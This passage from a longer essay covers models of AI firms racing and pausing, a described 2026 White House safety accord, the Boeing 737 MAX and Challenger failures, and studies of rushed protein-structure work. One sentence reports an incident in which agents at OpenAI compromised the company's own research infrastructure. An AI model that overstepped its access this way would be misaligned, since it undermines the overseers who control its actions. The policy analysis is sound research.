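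Doubts about the rival can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be of a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a rival that simply didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. If news takes two years on average, the result depends on the chance that the rival is rational:

- Below 9%, the firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
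- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out. At even odds, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. With a disaster rate of 0.55 a year instead of 1, the firms race forever unless each thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other is rational. At this lower rate, a 17% chance would be enough if news took one month instead of two years.

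Faster news doesn't always help, however. In the original example, take two firms that each see about an 8% chance that the other is rational:

| Average time for news to arrive | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 years | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | The firms always race forever |
| Under 7 months | Stopping first can be worthwhile |

This happens because the firms can end the race in two ways. They can agree to stop on the same day, but each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting for that confirmation, which undermines the agreement. Or one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes this less risky, because a rational rival follows sooner. In the middle row, news is fast enough to undermine an agreement to stop on the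 same day but too slow for either firm to risk going first.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a race can become more dangerous when rivals have information about their capabilities before making a one-time choice about safety. Here the information is about whether a rival has stopped, and it arrives while the other firm can still respond. So publishing test scores might make a race more dangerous even if letting inspectors confirm a pause would make it safer.

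### Waiting for safety research

AI companies can pause and start again, which the first model doesn't allow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change their speed at any time. Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, disaster occurs at a rate that may increase with how far above it the firm is, and the danger continues during a pause.

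The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by letting the laggard catch up and then advancing together at the speed of safety research. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own development at top speed raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant h, and the firms respond only to their current positions, there are three regions:

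- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Pacing gives up a fraction 1 − g of the top speed. When both firms pace, each loses (1 − g)(a − b) in profit growth, because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss from its own. A danger smaller than this isn't worth avoiding. A leader that slows down alone loses (1 − g)a, so if the danger is greater than that, slowing down is worthwhile even when the rival never does.

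For example, let a be 4% a month, b be 3%, and g be one half. The cutoffs are then 0.5% and 2% a month, or about 6% and 21% a year. Two firms would keep racing despite a 5% chance each year of a disaster that destroys them both. The firms count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2% and 0.8% a month.

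Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit the middle region, where both firms prefer pacing but one may not be able to start it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if a leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other breaks the pace.

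Faster safety research, a higher disaster rate and more patience all favour pacing, although patience makes no difference if the danger is constant above the threshold. Pacing also requires that safety research not be too far behind. In the example above, with a disaster rate of 1% a month and a discount rate of 1.5% a month, two equally advanced firms are willing to pause if safety research can catch up within about 32 months, but race on if it would take longer. So if firms put off an agreement for too long, safety research may fall so far behind that they no longer have a reason to make one.

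Hidden models make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival sees anything. In the same example, firms can keep pacing as long as they release each model within 33 months of building it. At a disaster rate of 0.6% a month, only slightly above the lower cutoff, the limit is less than seven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking models inside the companies. But their analysis covers only the danger from released models, so it leaves out incidents like the one at OpenAI, in which agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure.

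### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Both a shared danger and a prize for coming first push firms to go faster than they would together. Gan separates the two by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. The measure is the disaster rate added up over the whole period, so a reduction of 1% means that this total falls by 0.01. For three racing laboratories, the required reduction is 8.3%, which has three parts:

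- Impatience accounts for 0.25%, because a month's delay postpones all later profits.
- The shared danger adds 0.5%. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it demands three times the reduction.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%, because a laboratory that delays alone is less likely to win.

If a rule slowed all three laboratories equally, their chances of winning would stay the same, and they would weigh the whole danger. They would then accept a month's delay for as little as a 0.25% reduction in that danger. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each source of pressure. The period it covers runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

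| What drives the laboratories | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (one rule for all) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two sources of pressure multiply each other, so the importance of the prize depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the prize first accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule, and removing it second accounts for 39%, for an average of 65%. The average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

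Nobody has measured the 7.5%. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on making AI more capable, then set the advantage of a head start to produce that result. In the model, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The effect attributed to the contest is therefore whatever impatience and the shared danger do not explain. The table is better evidence that the two pressures reinforce each other than of how large either one is.

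The common rule in the last row is close to a complete halt, which no government is likely to impose. If a rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. If one laboratory alone slowed to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut their own research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

### The White House Accord

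On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Gan, who quotes from the text, it asks each company for four layers of control:

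- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the results

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It does not require companies to publish the audit results. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei said that the technology "has very real risks".

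Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still make companies put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the laboratories would also race harder, raising capabilities research from 50% to 75% of compute. If they put the same effort into safety under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%.

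The accord could be more useful as a first step towards verification. An auditor inside each company might be able to confirm that it was keeping to an agreed pace, which is what Fudenberg and Koh want from an outside evaluator. But the companies would first have to agree on a pace, and the auditors would have to report their findings to the rivals. None of the four layers sets a minimum test period either. The companies could set one at their regular meetings, although Gan notes that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns.

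### What each remedy changes

The table shows how various remedies would affect testing by the two battery companies when D = 1. Without a remedy, both skip their trials and expect to lose 0.5 each. Each row shows the effect of one change, applied to both companies.

| Remedy | What changes | Test length | Defect risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | none | 20% |
| Required minimum test period | T is at least 14 days | 14 days | 4.9% |
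| Liability for defects | L rises from 4 to 9 | 11.5 days | 6.4% |
| First to adopt pays the other 0.5 | D falls from 1 to 0.5, V from 1 to 0.5 | 11.5 days | 6.4% |
| Trials five times as fast | δ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a day | 2.6 days | 5.5% |

(The payment is due even if the upgrade proves defective, so in that row L also rises, to 4.5.)

A minimum test period is the most direct remedy, because it takes away the choice to stop early. A 14-day minimum helps both companies, cutting each one's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.12. But the rule sets only the length of testing, so a company in a hurry could run easy tests for two weeks. It also works badly if a serious competitor isn't bound by it. If a foreign rival takes ten days on average to arrive, a company that has to test for 14 days loses the race 75% of the time. Lawmakers would then be under pressure to shorten the minimum when competition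 was fiercest.

Liability lets the company decide how to test, which is useful if the company knows more about its upgrade than the regulator does. However, a court can't collect more than the company has. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster already ends all profits, so the threat of a later lawsuit would change nothing. Liability should work better for defects that the company survives. For larger ones, the company would have to pay in advance, for example through compulsory insurance that costs less for companies that test more. A rival that the courts can't reach is again a problem. Against a ten-day rival, the company with L = 9 tests for 6.9 days and loses half of its races, possibly to a competitor that doesn't test at all.

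Sharing the prize reduces the reason for hurrying instead of penalising the result. In the table, it has as much effect as more than doubling the loss from a defect. As with Bova and colleagues' pledge, the winner might refuse to pay. Money also covers only part of D. A promised share of the profits won't make a government much less afraid of domination by a rival state, and a company that never joined the agreement won't share anything.

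Verification doesn't change the payoffs, so on its own it gives neither company a reason to test for longer. It can, however, make a promise to test believable, or stop a company from hurrying because of an imaginary rival. Salib hopes that AIs could do something similar by showing each other their code. For an agreement about testing to work, each company must find out very quickly when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can often tolerate delays of months because their races last for years, but a company that learns after three weeks that its rival cut a 14-day trial to two days has probably lost already. Checking that a company has stopped training a large model is also probably easier than checking that it is testing one properly.

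Faster trials need no agreement and help even against a rival that the rules don't cover. With D = 1 and a ten-day rival, a company skips its trials if δ is 0.1 a day. If δ is 0.5, it tests for 2.2 days and the defect risk falls from 20% to 6.7%. Faster trials don't help with defects that trials can't find or that take a fixed amount of calendar time to appear. Companies may also use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan models a similar case in which safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%.

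## The Boeing 737 MAX, and how shortcuts become routine

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus aircraft, and records that came out later link that pressure to individual tests.

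Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Committee Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and test records quoted in the report are harder to dismiss than its judgements about motives.

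### From a rival's aircraft to a promise about training

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing played down the threat at first. The head of its airliner division told staff in January 2011 that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade instead of fitting new engines to the 737. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Boeing also believed it had no time to develop a new aircraft.

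Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines money. In December 2011, it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. By 2017, Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed, Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course.

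The clause gave Boeing a reason besides delay to avoid some tests. For the battery company in the earlier model, the only drawback of another day of trials is the delay. But if a test showed that pilots needed practice with a new system, Boeing might also have to pay the discount. A company in that position may avoid a test even if it's free and instant.

The programme was also under time pressure. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down the days to the first power-up and the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee that one of their mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

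In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its regression testing of the MAX's electronics to save money. Regression testing repeats old tests to check that changes haven't broken anything. For the same reason, Boeing also looked at cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator. These cuts are better evidence of the pressure Boeing was under than of the cause of the crashes, because regression tests mostly check old functions and the one behind the crashes was new.

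### One sensor and a stronger push

The new engines were too large to hang under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, which could lead to a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

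Each MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so a false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. An earlier version that Boeing had built for a military tanker had more safeguards. The tanker version used at least two sensors and pushed only once each time it activated, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

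In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. The engineer was also an authorised representative, an employee who checks compliance for the FAA. The sensors sit outside the aircraft near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. CNN later counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

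At that point MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a stronger version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed, and adopted the upgrade partly based on checks of the earlier version.

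A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing already had a warning that pilots might react too slowly. FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one test pilot dealt with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a word that in aviation normally means losing the aircraft. The engineer who wrote up the test asked whether Boeing should design MCAS on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept a lower hazard rating, which didn't require a second sensor.

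The ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or 737 MAX pilots.

Another chance came in June 2016, when MCAS repeatedly worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the aircraft's trim. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting decided that the problem did not require a redesign, and that the small changes they approved needed "no additional flight testing".

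The simulator tests also left out most of the alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, later found that Boeing had never tested how the combined alarms might affect a crew's response. So even the four-second result came from an easier situation than real crews would face.

### What happened between the crashes

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated in error on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

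In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

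A rough calculation shows why waiting might have seemed tolerable. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 3,600 aircraft (about the number on order when the FAA certified the MAX), each flying for 30 years, there would be one crash per 7,200 aircraft-years. If about 300 aircraft were in service between the two crashes, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1.5%.

But by my estimate, the first crash came after fewer than 200 aircraft-years. The FAA's estimate was probably far too low, unless the warnings sent to pilots afterwards, which at first did not mention MCAS by name, had removed nearly all of the danger. The FAA also had little to gain from a few more months of flights compared with the loss of another aircraft full of passengers.

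### How much of this did competition cause?

Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, blamed pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street" in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, instead summarises the findings as failures by engineers, deception by the company and errors in government oversight, all of which could occur without a competitor.

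Competition clearly explains why Boeing modified the 737 and largely explains the promise about training, but it explains the missing failure analysis less well. By the time Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016, it had been taking orders for almost five years. Airlines that had signed contracts and planned their fleets around the MAX were unlikely to leave over a delay of a few weeks. The risk of losing the market was greatest in 2011, but the promises Boeing made then kept it under pressure long afterwards.

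Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, but it had no comparable pair of crashes. Boeing had enough money to spend $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Some current and former employees told the committee that financial targets had been displacing engineering judgement since Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before the A320neo.

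Boeing could have made its mistake about pilots even without a rival. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries looked for research behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. With plenty of time, Boeing might still have relied on that guidance, although it would have had less reason to ignore its own ten-second result.

Concealment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to notes from their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

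The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. By November 2016, it had handed Boeing 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. In a company survey that year, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. FAA offices each had some of the information about MCAS, but none had all of it. More weeks of testing would not have fixed this unless somebody had also passed on the results.

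Boeing and the FAA maintained that certification had followed the rules. Boeing told the committee it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name, described it as new, and told regulators about its wider range. It also said no rule had required it to share the internal documents containing the ten-second result. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found no "noncompliances". The international panel agreed that Boeing had followed the process for modified aircraft, but thought the process included too little review of the combined effects of many separate changes.

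This defence supports changing the rules more than it supports trusting the aircraft. It also became harder to maintain in January 2021, when Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### Was it a rational gamble?

By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Boeing couldn't have known that figure in advance, but we can use it to ask how small the risk of disaster had to be for the shortcuts to pay.

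Avoiding simulator training saved Boeing at most about $391 million under the Southwest contract. Against a loss of $19 billion, avoiding the training was worthwhile only if it added less than 2.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Other airlines wanted the saving too, and if all 3,600 aircraft on order had come with the same discount, the break-even point would have been about 19 percentage points. A company that believed the risk was a few per cent, and counted only its own money, might therefore have thought it worth taking.

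Skipping the failure analysis is much harder to defend. Suppose the analysis had delayed deliveries by a month and permanently cost Boeing the profit on 40 aircraft. Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each, so the loss would have been at most $600 million, or 3.2% of $19 billion. Most of those sales would have been delayed rather than lost, so the true break-even point was probably well below 3%.

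The actual risk was probably much higher than that, even given what Boeing's engineers knew in 2016. If a false reading set off MCAS only once in 10,000 aircraft-years, and one crew in ten responded too slowly, a fleet of 3,600 aircraft flying for 30 years each would have about a 66% chance of at least one crash. Both of my assumptions are conservative. In Boeing's simulator test, one of the two pilots responded too slowly.

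So it was a bad gamble even for Boeing, but I doubt that anyone there consciously made it. When Teal approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him directly. In the models, whoever stops the trials knows the odds and the payoffs. At Boeing, different people knew different parts of the problem, and nobody seems to have put them together.

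The $19 billion also excludes most of the harm. Passengers bore the worst of the risk and had no say in the tests.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before letting a manufacturer approve a critical system, the FAA must itself check the assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids manufacturers to interfere with these employees' work.

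These changes address concealment and weak oversight more than haste. The act doesn't require a minimum period of testing or stop a manufacturer from promising customers the result of a test in advance.

Commercial pressure soon weakened one part of the law. The act required any airliner certified more than two years after its passage to have a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which the FAA had let Boeing leave out of the MAX. Two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were going to miss that deadline, and Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. In December 2022, Congress exempted both in return for smaller safety improvements. The exemption shows how hard it is to keep a rule once it threatens a product that customers have already ordered, though it may have been reasonable, since pilots can benefit from similar cockpits across a fleet.

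The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. Pilots must also train in a simulator. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The FAA then limited production, and raised the limit in October 2025. The following month, a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing after the company reached a $1.1 billion deal with prosecutors. At the start of 2026, the FAA had not yet certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10. Manufacturers have until May 2027 to set up the safety management systems that Congress called for in the 2020 act.

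### How a clean record shortens the next test

Boeing's shortcuts led to disaster within two years of the 737 MAX's first commercial flight, but most shortcuts don't. When nothing goes wrong, people reasonably lower their estimate of the risk, and the next shortcut becomes easier to justify.

Suppose the battery company starts out thinking that 10% of its upgrades have a defect. It gives this estimate the same weight as evidence from ten earlier upgrades, one of them defective. (Statisticians call this a Beta(1,9) prior.) Each clean upgrade adds one to the total, so after n clean upgrades in a row the estimate is

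1/(10 + n)

The estimate falls to 5% after 10 clean upgrades and 2.5% after 30. The next table shows how this affects testing against a 100-day rival, assuming coming second does no harm beyond missing the gain.

| Clean upgrades so far | Estimated defect probability | Best test length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17 days |
| 10 | 5% | 10 days |
| 30 | 2.5% | 3.2 days |
| 45 | 1.8% | none |

If the next upgrade resembles the earlier ones, the company is right to learn from them, and testing for 17 days every time would waste effort. But if the next upgrade is of a new kind, the record is weak evidence about it, and the estimate should go back towards 10%. Even a 20% chance that the upgrade is of a new kind raises the estimate after 30 clean upgrades from 2.5% to 4%. A self-improving agent has particular reason to worry about this, because each version is supposed to do things that earlier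 ones couldn't.

A record can also look clean because defects went undetected. If only one defect in five is ever detected, the estimated defect rate after 30 apparently clean upgrades should be about 6.5%, not 2.5%.

Another mistake is to count only accidents. Suppose 10% of upgrades start with a defect, and the company tests each one for 17 days, which cuts the risk at adoption to 1.8%. It then has a 58% chance of adopting 30 upgrades in a row without a defect. If it concludes from such a run that its upgrades are safe without testing, and stops testing them, the risk returns to 10%, because the trials were what had lowered it. To avoid this mistake, the company should count every defect that the trials catch as a failure.

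### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known account of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the decision to launch back to the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, when engineers first found that gas had damaged an O-ring. The design did not allow for this. The engineers studied the damage, decided that the seal still had enough margin, and approved further flights. As more damage appeared on later flights, the engineers gradually accepted it as normal. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*.

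Engineers and managers at NASA, the American space agency, recorded the damage, reviewed it and followed the agency's procedures. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Vaughan argues that the managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to their schedule. The schedule mattered mainly because it shaped how much proof everyone thought it sensible to require before delaying a launch.

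The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, objected to this reasoning. A damaged seal was a sign that the design wasn't working as intended, so a safe landing afterwards didn't show any safety margin. Feynman compared it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Challenger's record wasn't strictly clean, since it included a series of warnings that people had learned to count as successes.

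The forecast for the last launch was also near freezing, far below the 53°F (12°C) of the coldest earlier launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which obscured how much more common damage was on colder flights. All four flights below 65°F (18°C) had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

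Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used only data from before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F (about −1°C) and about 2% at 60°F (16°C), so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk.

The sociologist Charles Perrow criticised Vaughan for using culture to explain what was really a matter of power. The engineers objected the night before the launch. NASA managers challenged their advice, and a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Perrow's account seems to explain that night better, though Vaughan's seems stronger for the years of gradual acceptance that preceded it.

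Hindsight is also a danger. Nearly every organisation tolerates some departures from its original standards, and most never cause an accident, so after a disaster it's easy to find one and call it the cause. The idea is more useful before an accident, when people can ask whether they accept a departure because they understand it better or only because nothing has happened yet. In 2003, foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and led to the shuttle's destruction. Investigators found that foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights too, and that NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

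The 737 MAX fits Vaughan's account only in part. The stronger version of MCAS had no long history of harmless failures to make people complacent. Boeing's confidence came from the 737's long history, with thousands delivered, and from a long-held belief that pilots could handle a runaway stabiliser. Boeing carried that confidence over to a system that behaved differently. It also kept some of its warnings from the people who needed them, whereas the shuttle engineers had openly reviewed the damage to the O-rings.

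A closer match is a cockpit alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing found that the alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft. The company planned to fix the alert in 2020, when it launched another model, and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines about the fault. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft with the faulty alert.

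## Measured effects of racing and deadlines on checking

In structural biology, thousands of teams do the same kind of work under different levels of competition, and a public database provides quality scores for each result. This comes closer to a controlled comparison than the 737 MAX case, because nobody can rerun that programme without Airbus to see which tests Boeing would have kept.

### Races to solve proteins

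The shape of a protein helps explain what it does and which drugs might bind to it. To find the shape, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. A team that takes more time can get better crystals and a better fit, but another team may publish first.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) start from the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which researchers decide how long to let an idea mature in secret. They add an earlier decision about how much to invest in starting the project. A finished project's value is its potential times its quality, and whoever finishes second gets a smaller share of the credit.

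The model predicts that scientists will do their most rushed work on the most important problems, because their high potential attracts rivals. High potential by itself gives nobody a reason to hurry, since it raises the credit for coming first and second in the same proportion.

To test this, Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, each the first of its kind. They combined three measures of quality:

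- how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve
- how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it
- how many of the angles in the protein's backbone are implausible

The database calculates or checks these figures itself, so researchers can't inflate them. To estimate each structure's potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but that is enough to separate likely successes from obscure proteins.

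Protein structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom (the 10th percentile), with the chance rising from about 6% to 10%. A structure was in a race if a second team had already submitted the same protein when the first team's structure came out. Structures typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

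Careless scientists might simply prefer famous proteins, but that doesn't explain the result. The same lead researcher produces worse structures for high-potential proteins than for others, by about 0.5 standard deviations. (The difference in speed within one researcher's projects is too small to distinguish from chance.)

A more serious worry is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrinks the gap by only about a tenth. But proteins can be difficult for reasons other than size, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who work on similar proteins but have less reason to race.

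Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose mission is to map a wide variety of protein shapes. They publish papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. On low-potential proteins, the two kinds of team do work of about the same quality. As a protein's potential rises, quality falls for both, but much faster in the other laboratories.

If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, the difference between them is the effect of competition. That difference is about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work. The structural-genomics groups probably care a little about being first too, so 0.4 may be an underestimate.

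The structural-genomics groups also finish sooner on average, after about seven months compared with 20 for ordinary laboratories, largely because they often don't write a paper. Judging care by time alone would therefore identify the wrong teams as hasty. Ordinary laboratories appear to be the ones rushing, because they spend less time on a protein when more is at stake, while the structural-genomics groups spend slightly more.

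### Which checks researchers would drop

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with structural biologists, 309 of whom responded out of about 3,000. It asked them to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10%, and half read that it was above 90%. Those without a likely rival expected to finish in 17 months, and those with one in 11.

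The respondents also said which of six checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing the code, they would do before submitting the paper. A likely rival lowered the average score for planned checks by only 3.4%. The drop was larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment and for running additional ones, which are probably the slowest of the six checks.

People expected to save a third of their time while giving up surprisingly few checks. They may have planned to work longer hours or do each check less thoroughly, which yes-or-no answers wouldn't reveal. They may also have been reluctant to admit they would skip something. A regulator that asks an AI developer which tests it ran could face the same problem, because a developer in a hurry can still answer yes for every test.

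Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in several sciences besides structural biology, from ecology to optics. In every field, researchers expected to take less time when a rival was likely, and in most fields they also planned fewer checks. But only 8,237 of nearly 100,000 people completed this larger survey, and those who did may worry more than usual about competition.

In a separate question, structural biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57% for a modest project and 72% for one likely to reach a top journal. Only 6% to 10% of structures turned out to be in a race. Some scientists may therefore be rushing to beat rivals who don't exist, although the comparison isn't exact because the database counts only teams that nearly finished the same protein at the same time.

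### When someone can redo the work

Hill and Stein found that better structures of the same proteins, submitted later, closed about 75% of the quality gap due to racing. The first improvement appeared after 3.1 years on average.

Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, so the field pays for much of the work twice. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971. The range is wide because the number of repeats runs from about 19,000 to 55,000 depending on the definition, and each might cost from $80,000 to $160,000. Even for the low figure, Hill and Stein attribute every improved repeat to racing, though scientists would probably have redone some proteins anyway as their methods got better.

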